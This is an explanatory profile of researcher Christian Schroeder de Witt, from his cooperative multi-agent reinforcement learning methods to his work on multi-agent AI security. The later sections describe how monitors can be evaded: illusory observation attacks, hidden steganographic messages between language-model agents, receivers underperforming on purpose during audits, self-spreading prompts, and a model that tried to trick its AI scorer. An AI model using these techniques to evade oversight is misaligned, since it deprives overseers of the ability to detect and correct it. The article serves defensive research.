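# Christian Schroeder de Witt on multi-agent security and the risks of interacting AI agents

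## Schroeder de Witt's career and early work on cooperating agents

Christian Schroeder de Witt is a computer scientist who leads the Oxford Witt Lab at the University of Oxford. He studies multi-agent security, which covers threats that arise or grow when AI agents interact, and defences against those threats. An AI agent here is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, often using tools such as a web browser. Two or more agents that affect one another, through messages or a shared environment, form a multi-agent system. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so testing each one alone is not enough.

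Before he studied the risks of interacting agents, Schroeder de Witt worked for most of his early career on making groups of agents cooperate better. Several of the methods and test environments he helped build became standard in that field.

### Career and posts

Schroeder de Witt took master's degrees in physics and computer science at Oxford. During the computer science degree, he proved an incompleteness theorem in the mathematics of quantum computing, according to *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, a Foresight Institute profile from his postdoctoral years. Philip Torr and Shimon Whiteson supervised his Oxford doctorate, "Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning". He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Torr's group and spent time with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec.

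His exact title at Oxford is a little unclear. In June 2026, his department profile (University of Oxford, *Christian Schroeder De Witt*) listed him as an Associate Member of Faculty and Principal Investigator of the lab. A news item his department published on 30 September 2026 (University of Oxford, *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*) gives the head of the lab a visiting title. He may have changed posts over the summer, or he may hold both.

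A fellowship from the UK intelligence community funded Schroeder de Witt's work on detecting AI-generated media and messages hidden in them. In 2025 he won a research fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering and an Early Career Fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences. His largest award came in 2026, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, awarded him about £2.3 million for a project on "systemic alignment and introspection" in multi-agent AI, as the University of Oxford's *Two EPSRC Open Fellowships awarded to Oxford engineers* reports.

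Several of these institutions credit him with creating his field. On pages both titled *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor, calls him "a founder of the field of multi-agent security", and Schmidt Sciences says his work "has defined the emerging field". The announcement of the 2026 award says more cautiously that he "has helped define and formalise" the field. This last wording fits the record best, because profiles of fellows and mentors are partly promotional, and even the 2023 workshop that gave the field its name had six organisers, with Schroeder de Witt listed first.

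### How agents learn to act as a team

The early papers all concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. It learns a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it has observed. In the cooperative version, every agent receives the same reward, so there is no conflict of interest. The difficulty is coordination, because each agent must act on a partial view of the scene while the reward depends on what all of them do.

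One could treat the whole team as a single agent that picks a joint action, meaning one action for each member. This soon becomes unworkable because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Eight agents with ten actions each have a hundred million joint actions at every step. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and what an agent learned earlier about the value of an action may no longer hold.

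Researchers often use a compromise called centralised training, decentralised execution. They train the agents together in a simulator, with full information about the state of the world and about each other, and then have each agent act only on what it observes itself. The open problem in 2018 was how to use the extra information in training to learn policies that work without it.

### QMIX

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2018) offered an answer that became a standard method. Schroeder de Witt was the third of six authors, after joint lead authors Tabish Rashid and Mikayel Samvelyan.

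QMIX belongs to a family of methods that learn Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of how much reward will follow, in total, if an agent takes a given action now. Later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Each agent a in QMIX has its own small neural network, which turns that agent's observations into a value Q_a for each of its possible actions. During training a second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into a single number for the whole team, Q_tot. The constraint on this combination is the main idea of the paper:

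∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

If one agent's value rises and the others stay the same, the team's value cannot fall. So if the agents start from any joint action and switch, one after another, to the action each rates highest, no switch can lower Q_tot. When every agent has picked its highest-rated action, the team has therefore found the joint action with the highest Q_tot. In the example above, this requires only eighty values, rather than a search through a hundred million combinations.

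The mixing network satisfies the constraint by using only non-negative weights. Other networks generate those weights from the full state of the simulated world, so how the individual values combine can vary with the situation. The whole system is trained on the shared reward. After training, the mixing network can be removed, since each agent needs only its own values to act.

QMIX was designed to improve on value decomposition networks (VDN), which add up the agents' individual values. Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show the limits of adding values. Agent 1 first chooses between two follow-up games. The first gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The second gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A sum cannot fit the second game, because the rewards for matching choices (8 and 0) would have to add up to the same total as the rewards for differing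 choices (1 and 1). After training with random exploration, VDN and QMIX valued the second game as follows.

| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| (A, B) | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| (B, A) | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| (B, B) | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN puts the best outcome at 6.51, below the safe 7, so it takes the safe game and gets 7. QMIX gets 8.

QMIX's own constraint has a price too, and a different game shows it. Two players each choose A or B, at the same moment:

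| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 |

If agent 1 values A at least as highly as B, the constraint requires the team's value for (A, B) to be at least that for (B, B), but the true values are −12 and 0. If agent 1 values B at least as highly as A, (B, A) must be worth at least as much as (A, A), but the true values are −12 and 8. One of these cases must hold, and each contradicts the table, so no setting of the networks can reproduce it. Agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 does at the same moment, and a single ranking of agent 1's actions cannot express that. The original paper acknowledges this limit.

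QMIX can still lead agents to the best choice in a game it cannot represent. Its closest fit to this table, measured by squared error, is 8 for (A, A) and −8 for the other three cells. Those three values are wrong, but the agents still pick (A, A). It takes a larger game to make them choose badly. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) used a version with three actions per agent in *Weighted QMIX*, a follow-up without Schroeder de Witt. Four of its nine cells have a payoff of 0. The paper gives QMIX's best fit as a table that values (A, A) at −12, which leads the agents to choose a cell with an actual payoff of 0.

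The arithmetic of that example is slightly off. The printed fit has a squared error of 400, but a table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else also obeys the constraint, has an error of 288, and leads to the right choice. The failure does occur with a fourth action of the same kind, because the best fit that favours (A, A) then has an error of about 518, while a fit that does not favour it has an error of about 343. QMIX gives every joint action equal weight when it looks for a fit, so many mediocre outcomes can outweigh a single excellent one. The follow-up paper gave the better joint actions more weight and proved that, in an idealised setting, suitable weights always recover the best joint action.

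### StarCraft as a test of teamwork

Matrix games isolate a mechanism but do not show that a method is useful, so for the 2018 paper the researchers tested theirs in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies. Each agent controlled a single soldier in a small battle, rather than playing the full game, and saw only what was within that soldier's sight range. The enemy followed the game's built-in script at medium difficulty. The agents could move in four directions, attack an enemy in range, stop, or do nothing. The researchers switched off the units' automatic reactions, such as returning fire, so the agents had to learn those too.

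On six maps with equal forces on both sides, QMIX was the strongest method overall, and its lead was widest when armies mixed unit types. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone, did not win consistently on any map. QMIX and VDN agents also learned different tactics. With two Stalkers (ranged units) and three Zealots (close fighters that are strong against Stalkers), the QMIX agents used their Zealots to block the enemy's Zealots while the Stalkers fired from a safe distance. The VDN agents ran to the left and then attacked, regardless of which units faced each other.

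A few of the results look less impressive. On the map with eight identical Marines, VDN did as well as QMIX. A hand-written rule that told every unit to attack the nearest enemy did nearly as well, though it had the advantage of information about the whole map. QMIX's main novelty, non-linear mixing, was not always necessary on maps with identical units.

These battles grew into a public benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, released in 2019. It tests whether agents linked only through training can learn to coordinate when each has a high-dimensional but partial, local view. Some scenarios are lopsided, such as two large Colossi against 64 small Zerglings. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the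 QMIX paper, explains why the field wanted a benchmark like this. Standard tests had helped single-agent research move fast, while multi-agent work still relied largely on small grid worlds and had no demanding common test for teams of more than five. The team also released PyMARL, a code library with several competing methods, so that other groups could compare them under the same conditions. QMIX again performed best on SMAC. The same people had designed the method and the test, which is a reason for some caution, though the open code made the result easy for others to check.

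### Coordination without messages

Schroeder de Witt was first author of *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the early paper closest to his later concerns. Agents that act on separate observations struggle with tasks that require simultaneous agreement, such as the game with rewards of 8 or −12. He and his coauthors looked for a way for such agents to coordinate without communicating.

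Agents can coordinate without communicating by using common knowledge, a concept from logic and game theory. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It arises when agents can work out parts of each other's observations. For example, two soldiers who can see each other and know each other's sight range can each work out which enemies they both see, and they arrive at the same list. If both feed that list into the same policy, with the same pre-arranged random numbers for any random choices, they compute the same joint action without exchanging messages. Each then carries out its own half of that action.

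The method arranges such policies in a hierarchy. The top policy uses what the whole group has in common to divide the agents into smaller groups. A policy for a small group can then either choose a joint action or let each member act on everything it individually sees. Members of a smaller group have more in common, but fewer agents can coordinate. The paper reported better results than comparable methods on a matrix game and on StarCraft battles. In the journal version of QMIX, Rashid and colleagues objected that this method and several related ones learn only from experience generated by the current policy, which can make them use data inefficiently, and that they can get stuck on mediocre solutions.

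The approach also depends on agents correctly judging what the others can see. A soldier who misjudges a comrade's field of view will carry out one part of a joint plan that the comrade never formed.

### Independent learners and a factored critic

Schroeder de Witt then led the paper *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, which cast doubt on an assumption the field largely took for granted by 2020, that good teamwork needed a jointly learned value. Its method, independent PPO (IPPO), has each agent learn by itself with proximal policy optimisation, a popular algorithm that limits how far a policy can shift in a single update. The agents estimate only their own local values, with no mixing network or similar component connecting them. On SMAC, with little tuning, IPPO matched or beat leading joint methods, including QMIX.

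This is compatible with the 2018 result, even though independent learners lost every comparison there. Those learners used Q-learning, which works badly when teammates keep changing their behaviour. If every agent's policy can change only a little at a time, each agent has more stable teammates, and the IPPO paper suggested that this kind of robustness might explain IPPO's success. The 2018 comparison showed that one form of independent learning fails, but not that independence caused the failure.

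The other line of work extended these ideas from soldiers, which choose from a short list of commands, to robots, whose motors accept any value in a range. This is a problem for QMIX because an agent can no longer compare all its actions and choose the best. In a 2020 paper, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues introduced COMIX, which keeps QMIX's mixing network but finds good actions by sampling a batch, keeping the best, and sampling again near those. Rashid and colleagues report that COMIX outperformed MADDPG, until then the leading method, on a new set of tests called Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

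Those tests divide the body of a simulated robot from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, among several agents. A two-legged runner with six joints can be split into two agents, one for each leg, or six agents with one joint each. Every agent observes its own joints and, if the experimenter allows it, those of its neighbours along the body. All the agents receive the same reward for moving the robot forward. They have to coordinate because they share a body, and the robot falls if the agent controlling the front leg ignores the back leg.

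FACMAC, which Bei Peng and colleagues published in 2021 with Schroeder de Witt as third author, dropped QMIX's restriction. It is an actor-critic method, and TU Delft's *Christian A. Schroeder de Witt* page, which lists his publications, compares it to MADDPG, another method of this kind. Each agent has its own network, the actor, which chooses actions. A separate critic estimates how good the joint action was and is used only to train the actors. QMIX chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so it needs the constraint to guarantee that the best joint action follows from each agent's own ranking. FACMAC does not need it because its critic does not choose actions. The critic is still built from per-agent parts, which keeps it manageable with many agents, but the parts may combine in any way, including ways in which one agent's gain lowers the team's value. The paper reported that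 a critic without the constraint solved some tasks that both the constrained version and a single undivided critic failed to solve.

### What became of the methods and the benchmark

The most damaging criticism of this body of work concerns SMAC, a benchmark meant to test how agents act on partial observations. The criticism came partly from SMAC's own creators. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues, among them Samvelyan, Jakob Foerster and Whiteson, published *SMACv2*, which showed that the original benchmark often did not require agents to observe much. They trained agents that received almost no information beyond how many steps had passed, so the agents could only learn a fixed sequence of moves. These agents still won a substantial share of their battles on many SMAC maps, because the scenarios began in much the same way each time and involved very little chance.

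SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions, and tests agents on battles they have not seen before. The criticism of SMAC affects every ranking that relied on it. It is especially relevant to IPPO, because if SMAC required less coordination in response to events than its designers believed, the success of independent learners on it is weaker evidence that joint learning is unnecessary. The criticism matters less for QMIX's theory, which rests on proofs and small games rather than StarCraft results.

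*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a section on QMIX and repeats the warning that it may not be able to approximate the true joint values in every problem. Schroeder de Witt has since moved to other research. His University of Oxford profile lists multi-agent reinforcement learning under "prior work", and the agents in his lab's 2026 experiments are already trained large language models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, that communicate in ordinary text.

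Schroeder de Witt's stated reasons for taking up the new subject concern concealment. By then he had also contributed to a result on perfectly secure steganography, the hiding of messages so that no observer can tell they are there. Introducing his Foresight Institute talk, *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, he argued that advanced agents' capacity for "perfect stealth" would soon be the biggest concern in AI safety, because behaviour that is undetectable in principle undermines current approaches to multi-agent security. This explains why he thinks the subject is urgent, but not why he left his earlier one. One possible connection is the common knowledge paper, whose agents coordinated without sending messages that anyone could intercept. That was an achievement in StarCraft, but it would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring such agents.

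## Illusory attacks and the limits of detection

Schroeder de Witt argues that watching how agents behave is not enough to detect some threats. His clearest evidence concerns attacks that alter what an agent observes, for example by feeding false camera images to a self-driving car. In an illusory attack, the false observations stay statistically close to what the agent would normally see, so they give the agent or a monitor little sign of an attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and was published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Schroeder de Witt was the last of its seven authors.

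### Why earlier attacks were easy to notice

Researchers already knew that changes to an agent's observations can make it fail. Early work was on image classifiers, which process one image at a time, so attackers only had to keep each change small. Researchers kept this rule when they studied agents. But an agent receives a sequence of observations, and physics links each one to the last. If an agent is balancing a pole on a cart, the pole cannot jump from left to right between two frames. An attacker who alters each frame separately can produce such jumps, which reveal the attack.

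Defenders can also try to make agents tolerate false observations, but this works poorly against large changes. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a standard defence that adds noise so that small changes matter less. When attackers could shift observations by at most 0.05, on a scale where the largest normal value is 1, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average, compared with 15% at a limit of 0.2. A second defence, which trains the agent against an attacker, improved it by 10% and 8% at the same two limits. Against large changes, a defender has to notice the attack and respond, perhaps by shutting the machine down.

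### How the definition limits detectability

The definition compares two probability distributions over whole episodes, where an episode is one run of a task from start to finish. Call the distribution of what the agent sees and does without interference P, and the distribution under attack Q. An illusory attack lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over normal episodes, of the logarithm of P/Q, where P and Q are the probabilities of an episode without and with the attack. If the divergence is zero, the distributions are identical and no test can tell them apart. The paper calls this a perfect illusory attack. Its use of KL divergence comes from steganography, where Christian Cachin used the measure in 1998 to define how well a message is hidden.

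A small game in the paper shows how an attack can do damage at zero divergence. The game starts in state A one time in three and in state B otherwise. The agent sees the state, picks an action, and earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the agent then sees A two times in three, and a monitor that counts the reported states will detect the change. A subtler attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent now sees A one time in three, exactly as it would without an attack, although two reports in three are false. Its average reward falls to 1/6, so the second attacker does nearly as much damage as the first while staying perfectly concealed.

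The same theory gives a bound that any monitor must respect. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed attacks, then

α ln(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) ln((1−α)/β) ≤ total divergence

Franzmeyer and colleagues state the bound but do not work out what it means for a defender. The figures below are a separate calculation from it. Suppose a monitor should catch 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms, so that α and β are both 0.05. The left side is then 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so the monitor needs at least this many:

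| Divergence per episode | Minimum number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 0.23 (the attacker who always lies in the game above) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 265 |
| 0.001 | 2,650 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

These are minimums, and a real monitor may need more, but they are not wildly optimistic. Suppose an attack causes something that never normally happens, but only in 1% of episodes. Its divergence is about 0.01, and a monitor that only checks for that event needs 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

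The defender needs to know how much harm an attacker can do in 265 episodes. A slightly mistimed delivery in each episode may be tolerable, but if one episode is enough to crash an aircraft, a monitor that needs hundreds of episodes to detect an attack is useless, even though the attack is detectable in principle.

### Tests against a detector and against people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks in four standard simulations. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright. In Hopper and HalfCheetah it has to move a simulated robot forward. The detector, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns what normal episodes look like and scores departures from them. The researchers set its alarm to go off in about 3% of normal episodes.

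The table gives the agent's average reward, with the share of episodes that set off the alarm in brackets. SA-MDP, an earlier attack, and the learned illusory attack could each shift observations by up to 0.2, and the perfect attack by up to 1.

| Simulation | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
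| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The earlier attack usually did more damage, but the detector caught it nearly every time. With the illusory attacks, the detector raised an alarm about as often as it did with no attack, or less often. Hiding the attack barely reduced the damage in CartPole but reduced it a lot in Hopper, where the perfect illusory attack lowered the agent's reward by less than a third.

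The learned attacks are less invisible than the table suggests. The researchers chose ε for each simulation based on this detector's sensitivity there, so a different detector might do better. The 0% for HalfCheetah is also suspiciously low. Normal episodes set off the alarm about 3% of the time, so a hundred in a row without an alarm would be unusual, and a monitor that counted alarms could detect this.

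The perfect attacks do not have this weakness. The agent in effect watches a simulated episode that obeys normal physics, while the real machine does something else. But the attacker must control everything the agent observes and know how the environment behaves. The agent must also have no independent sign of how well it is doing, and the paper assumes that it does not see its true reward during use. A single trustworthy sensor outside the attacker's control could expose the attack. The paper recommends better protection for sensors and hardware, as well as better detectors.

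Ten graduate students then watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those in which the system seemed different from a normal one they had seen first. None of them knew what the study was about.

| Clip | Share marked as suspicious |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 81.4% |
| MNP, another earlier attack (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

People clearly noticed the earlier attacks, but the study is weaker evidence that they cannot notice illusory ones. With only ten participants, it could have missed a real difference, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. The researchers also added an extra penalty to the illusory attacks in this study, so these attacks differed slightly from the ones the detector faced.

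### From hidden threats to limits on harm

Similar results exist for messages between agents and for behaviour hidden inside a model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda that Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues published in 2025 and rewrote in 2026, brings these results together. In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and four coauthors showed that a sender can hide messages in a generative model's output without changing the output's statistics at all. Motwani and colleagues (2024), with Schroeder de Witt as last author, found that language models can pass secret messages without an equally capable overseer noticing, and that larger models are better at it. Draguns and colleagues (2024) showed that an adversary can plant a backdoor, a behaviour activated by a secret trigger, that testing cannot elicit.

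Schroeder de Witt infers that detection is not enough. If a harmful agent can look exactly like a harmless one, whoever runs the environment must limit what any agent can do, through its permissions, resources and the rules for interaction. An agent that can spend at most £100 a day cannot steal more than £100 a day, even if no one catches it. The agenda develops such limits into a research programme on environment design.

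This advice is sound even if perfect concealment turns out to be rare, since security engineers have long given programs only the access they need. But limits also make agents less useful. For example, the agent with a £100 spending limit cannot buy a car. How much usefulness to give up depends on how often undetectable threats will arise in practice, which none of these results measures.

These results also rest on assumptions. The agenda says that secret collusion and illusory attacks may completely evade passive monitoring, which does not change the agents' messages. It reports poor results from active monitoring that paraphrases every message before passing it on. In one test, a team of agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to program simple games, but in only 3 or 4 when another model paraphrased their messages. Some hidden channels also survived paraphrasing. Results about watching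 messages also don't rule out a monitor that reads agents' internal activity, which Schroeder de Witt's lab has since tried.

Perfectly secure steganography also requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. Two agents from different companies that meet for the first time would not normally have one. But Von Ahn and Hopper showed in 2004 that agents can covertly agree on a key if they have access to public-key infrastructure, the system of published keys that lets computers verify each other's identity. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a 2026 scheme by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir removes even that condition. They also point out that several proposals for governing AI agents would introduce public-key infrastructure to make agents accountable, but colluding agents could use the same infrastructure to authenticate their hidden messages.

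The agenda leaves the formal treatment of undetectable threats to a forthcoming paper by Schroeder de Witt. It proves no general theorem itself, so its argument depends on these separate results, each with its own conditions. It describes some attacks as "fundamentally outside the reach of detection-based defenses", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim it makes elsewhere, that defenders should not rely exclusively on detection.

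### Looking for consequences instead of messages

People and machines usually send hidden messages so that the receiver will use them, and that use may be visible even if the message is not. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) builds a method on this observation. Schroeder de Witt is one of its nine authors, so he helped write a partial answer to his own argument.

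The method compares the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor gives both of them a task with known answers, once with the suspicious text and once without it, and measures how much the text helps each. The steganographic gap is the difference:

gap = receiver's gain from the text − sentinel's gain from the text

Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the text's usefulness to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel. The text can produce this result even if it is statistically identical to ordinary writing.

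Current models are poor at steganography, so Anwar and colleagues simulated it. In the simplest test, the receiver read plain reasoning notes while the sentinel read a copy with some words in a simple cipher. With two equally capable models, the normalised gap rose from 0 for plain text to 1 when every word was in cipher. In another test, they trained models to track coin flips using codewords such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 between a model with four codewords and a sentinel that knew none. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel knew two of them, and was close to zero when both models were the same.

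The measure also should not indicate steganography when nothing is secret. The researchers trained a model to write summaries of loan applications in a positive or negative tone, depending on the applicant's nationality. The tone revealed the decision, but any capable model could read it, and the gap was not positive. That is the correct result for a test of steganography, though a bank's regulator would still want to know about the bias.

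In a further experiment, the researchers planted six different codes in loan summaries, and the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points on all six. Part of one gap arose because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel. When the sentinel first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. A positive gap can therefore occur because the sentinel is confused or weaker than the receiver, even if no one is hiding anything.

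Missed messages are the more serious problem. The test can detect a message only if the auditor chooses a task that the hidden information helps with and the effect appears during the test. A receiver that suspects a test can also perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap can be exactly zero while a message is present. In their construction, the sender hides one bit, a 0 or a 1, by combining it with a random second bit. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and the sender encrypts this result before sending it. During the test, the receiver can decrypt the message but does not know the second bit, so it learns nothing about the first. When it later learns the second bit, perhaps from a public announcement, it can work out the first.

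The experiments used ciphers, codewords and stylistic cues, so only theory supports the claim that the method works against perfectly secure steganography. In the main tests, a single model played both sender and receiver. Extending the method to separate agents is mathematically trivial, as stated in the paper, but in practice the auditor must be able to rerun the receiver on the same text in a controlled setting. A company can do this with its own models, but the operator of an open marketplace usually has no copy of the agents that strangers send there.

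## The multi-agent security agenda and the report on multi-agent risks

Hidden messages and false observations are two of the many threats that can arise when AI agents interact. Since 2023, Schroeder de Witt and a growing number of coauthors have tried to establish the study of these threats as a field of research.

### The 2023 workshop and the report that followed

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues introduced the field in 2023 with the workshop "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety" at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop's schedule lists sixteen contributed presentations. On 31 January 2024, Schroeder de Witt gave a talk titled "Multi-Agent Security" at Wolfson College, Oxford, according to OxTalks, the university's events listing.

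Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, previewed a large report in a keynote at the workshop. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) argued that systems of many advanced agents would arrive soon, that their risks differ in kind from those of a single agent, and that too few people were working on them.

The report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), came out in February with 44 authors. It leaves out any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way, and sorts the rest into three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

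To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American traffic rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. In 40 simulations on a two-lane road, the pair blocked the ambulance 31 times, while copies without this training blocked it twice. The researchers chose conflicting rules, so the experiment shows how such a failure works but not how often real agents would fail to coordinate.

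Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, or pass errors along a network. Training and competition may favour bad behaviour, and agents that keep adapting to each other can create feedback loops. Agents lose the benefits of cooperation when they cannot trust each other, but the ability to make binding promises also lets them make credible threats. A group may acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has. The seventh factor is multi-agent security.

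The evidence for these factors is uneven. To show how errors spread, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions using the original articles, but under 60% using the eighth rewrite. The researchers give no case study for emergent goals and abilities, and they acknowledge that this discussion is speculative.

According to an appendix on author roles, Schroeder de Witt led the chapter on security, which takes up about four of the report's 48 pages, and helped with a hackathon that produced some of the case studies. Igor Krawczuk and Sumeet Motwani contributed to the chapter, and Nika Haghtalab advised on it. The appendix does not credit Schroeder de Witt with the report's overall scheme of failures and risk factors.

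His chapter includes an experiment on AI overseers, contributed by Alexander Meinke. Meinke trained a small Llama model on 120 invented documents that described ways to trick language models, then asked it for film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the model expected an AI to score the reviews from 0 to 10, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000. It never tried this when it expected a human scorer, although the documents had not taught it when to use the trick.

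### Safe parts that form an unsafe whole

Schroeder de Witt developed the chapter into *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which he published as sole author in May 2025. The April 2026 version has 24 authors, and the second listed is Klaudia Krawiecka, who had helped organise the workshop. Both versions reuse case studies and some wording from the Hammond report, so they are not an independent assessment of the same risks.

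The agenda defines multi-agent security broadly. It covers threats that are created or worsened by interactions between agents, or between agents and people or institutions, including interactions through a shared environment. Ordinary phishing counts, for example, if a fleet of agents makes it much worse.

The central claim of the 2026 version is that security is non-compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Suppose one agent can read a customer database but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot read the database. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they can if they are able to message each other. Testing each agent separately would miss this risk.

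The agenda's main evidence comes from Jones and colleagues (2024), who combined two language models to write vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests. Llama 2 70B was weaker, but the version they used had no working safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, because Claude did the difficult but innocent-looking parts and Llama did the easy but openly harmful ones.

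This shows that testing models individually can miss serious misuse. It is weaker evidence about independent agents that meet on the internet, because here an adversary controlled both models and divided the work between them. The Llama model was "safe" only because it was not capable enough to do the whole task.

### Ten threats and eight ways to compare them

The 2025 version listed eleven classes of threat. The 2026 version has ten, because it adds physical attacks and treats stealth and emergence as problems that affect every class. The grouping below is for convenience and does not come from the agenda.

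| Group | Threat class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Privacy and information integrity | An agent's summary reveals data that its reader should not see |
| | Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages in ordinary text |
| Many agents against one target | Swarm attacks | Thousands of agents overload a service |
| | Heterogeneous attacks | A capable model and a permissive one share a harmful task |
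| Agents against each other | Exploitation | An agent gradually steers its partner into accepting worse deals |
| | Overseer attacks | An agent tricks the AI that monitors it |
| | Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents exhaust a resource that all of them need |
| Wider damage | Cascade attacks | A malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent |
| | Physical and embodied attacks | One hacked robot corrupts its fleet's shared map |
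| | Sociotechnical threats | Many bots create a false impression of public agreement |

The 2026 version also adds eight dimensions along which attacks vary, to help defenders see which defences could work. A self-copying prompt is one such attack. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that a malicious instruction can make an agent forward it to other agents, which then do the same. The agenda does not score this attack on its dimensions, but its definitions suggest the following.

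| Dimension | Question | Self-copying prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Does it leave an observable sign? | Usually, since it travels as text, but an attacker can disguise it |
| Locality | Does it affect one agent, several or all? | It starts with one and can reach all |
| Cascading | Does it reach agents the attacker never contacted? | Yes |
| Multi-step composition | Does it combine steps that each look harmless? | Only if infected agents divide up a further task |
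| Time horizon | Does it act at once or over a long period? | At once, or much later if an agent stores it in memory |
| Attributability | Can anyone trace its source? | With difficulty, since each victim receives it from another victim |
| Directness | Did an attacker cause it? | Yes |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | Owners can clear the agents' memories but cannot recall stolen data |

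This profile favours defences that act on the network, such as filtering messages and cutting connections quickly. Testing one agent is not enough, because the same agent can be safe in one network and dangerous in another. Suppose each agent obeys a self-spreading prompt 5% of the time. If an infected agent messages 10 others, it infects 0.5 of them on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it messages 100 others, it infects five on average, and the outbreak grows. Real outbreaks may be worse than this suggests, because agents built on the same model tend to obey the same prompts.

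Four further problems affect all ten classes. Some attacks leave nothing to detect (stealth), and harmful behaviour can arise without any attacker (emergence). The other two are trade-offs, since security measures can make a system less useful and can undermine each other. For example, closer monitoring can reveal an attack but also exposes private conversations.

### The cost of rewording messages

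The agenda uses the paraphrasing test mentioned earlier to measure the security-utility trade-off, the loss of useful performance that a security measure causes. Rewording every message between agents should destroy any code hidden in the choice of words. The test used ChatDev, a system in which AI agents take the roles of a software company's staff. The agents tried to program each of five games ten times. In one condition, a separate model reworded each message in isolation, and in a second condition it took the context into account.

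| Fully successful attempts | No rewording | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeGenerator | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2048 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WordExpand | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Poker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
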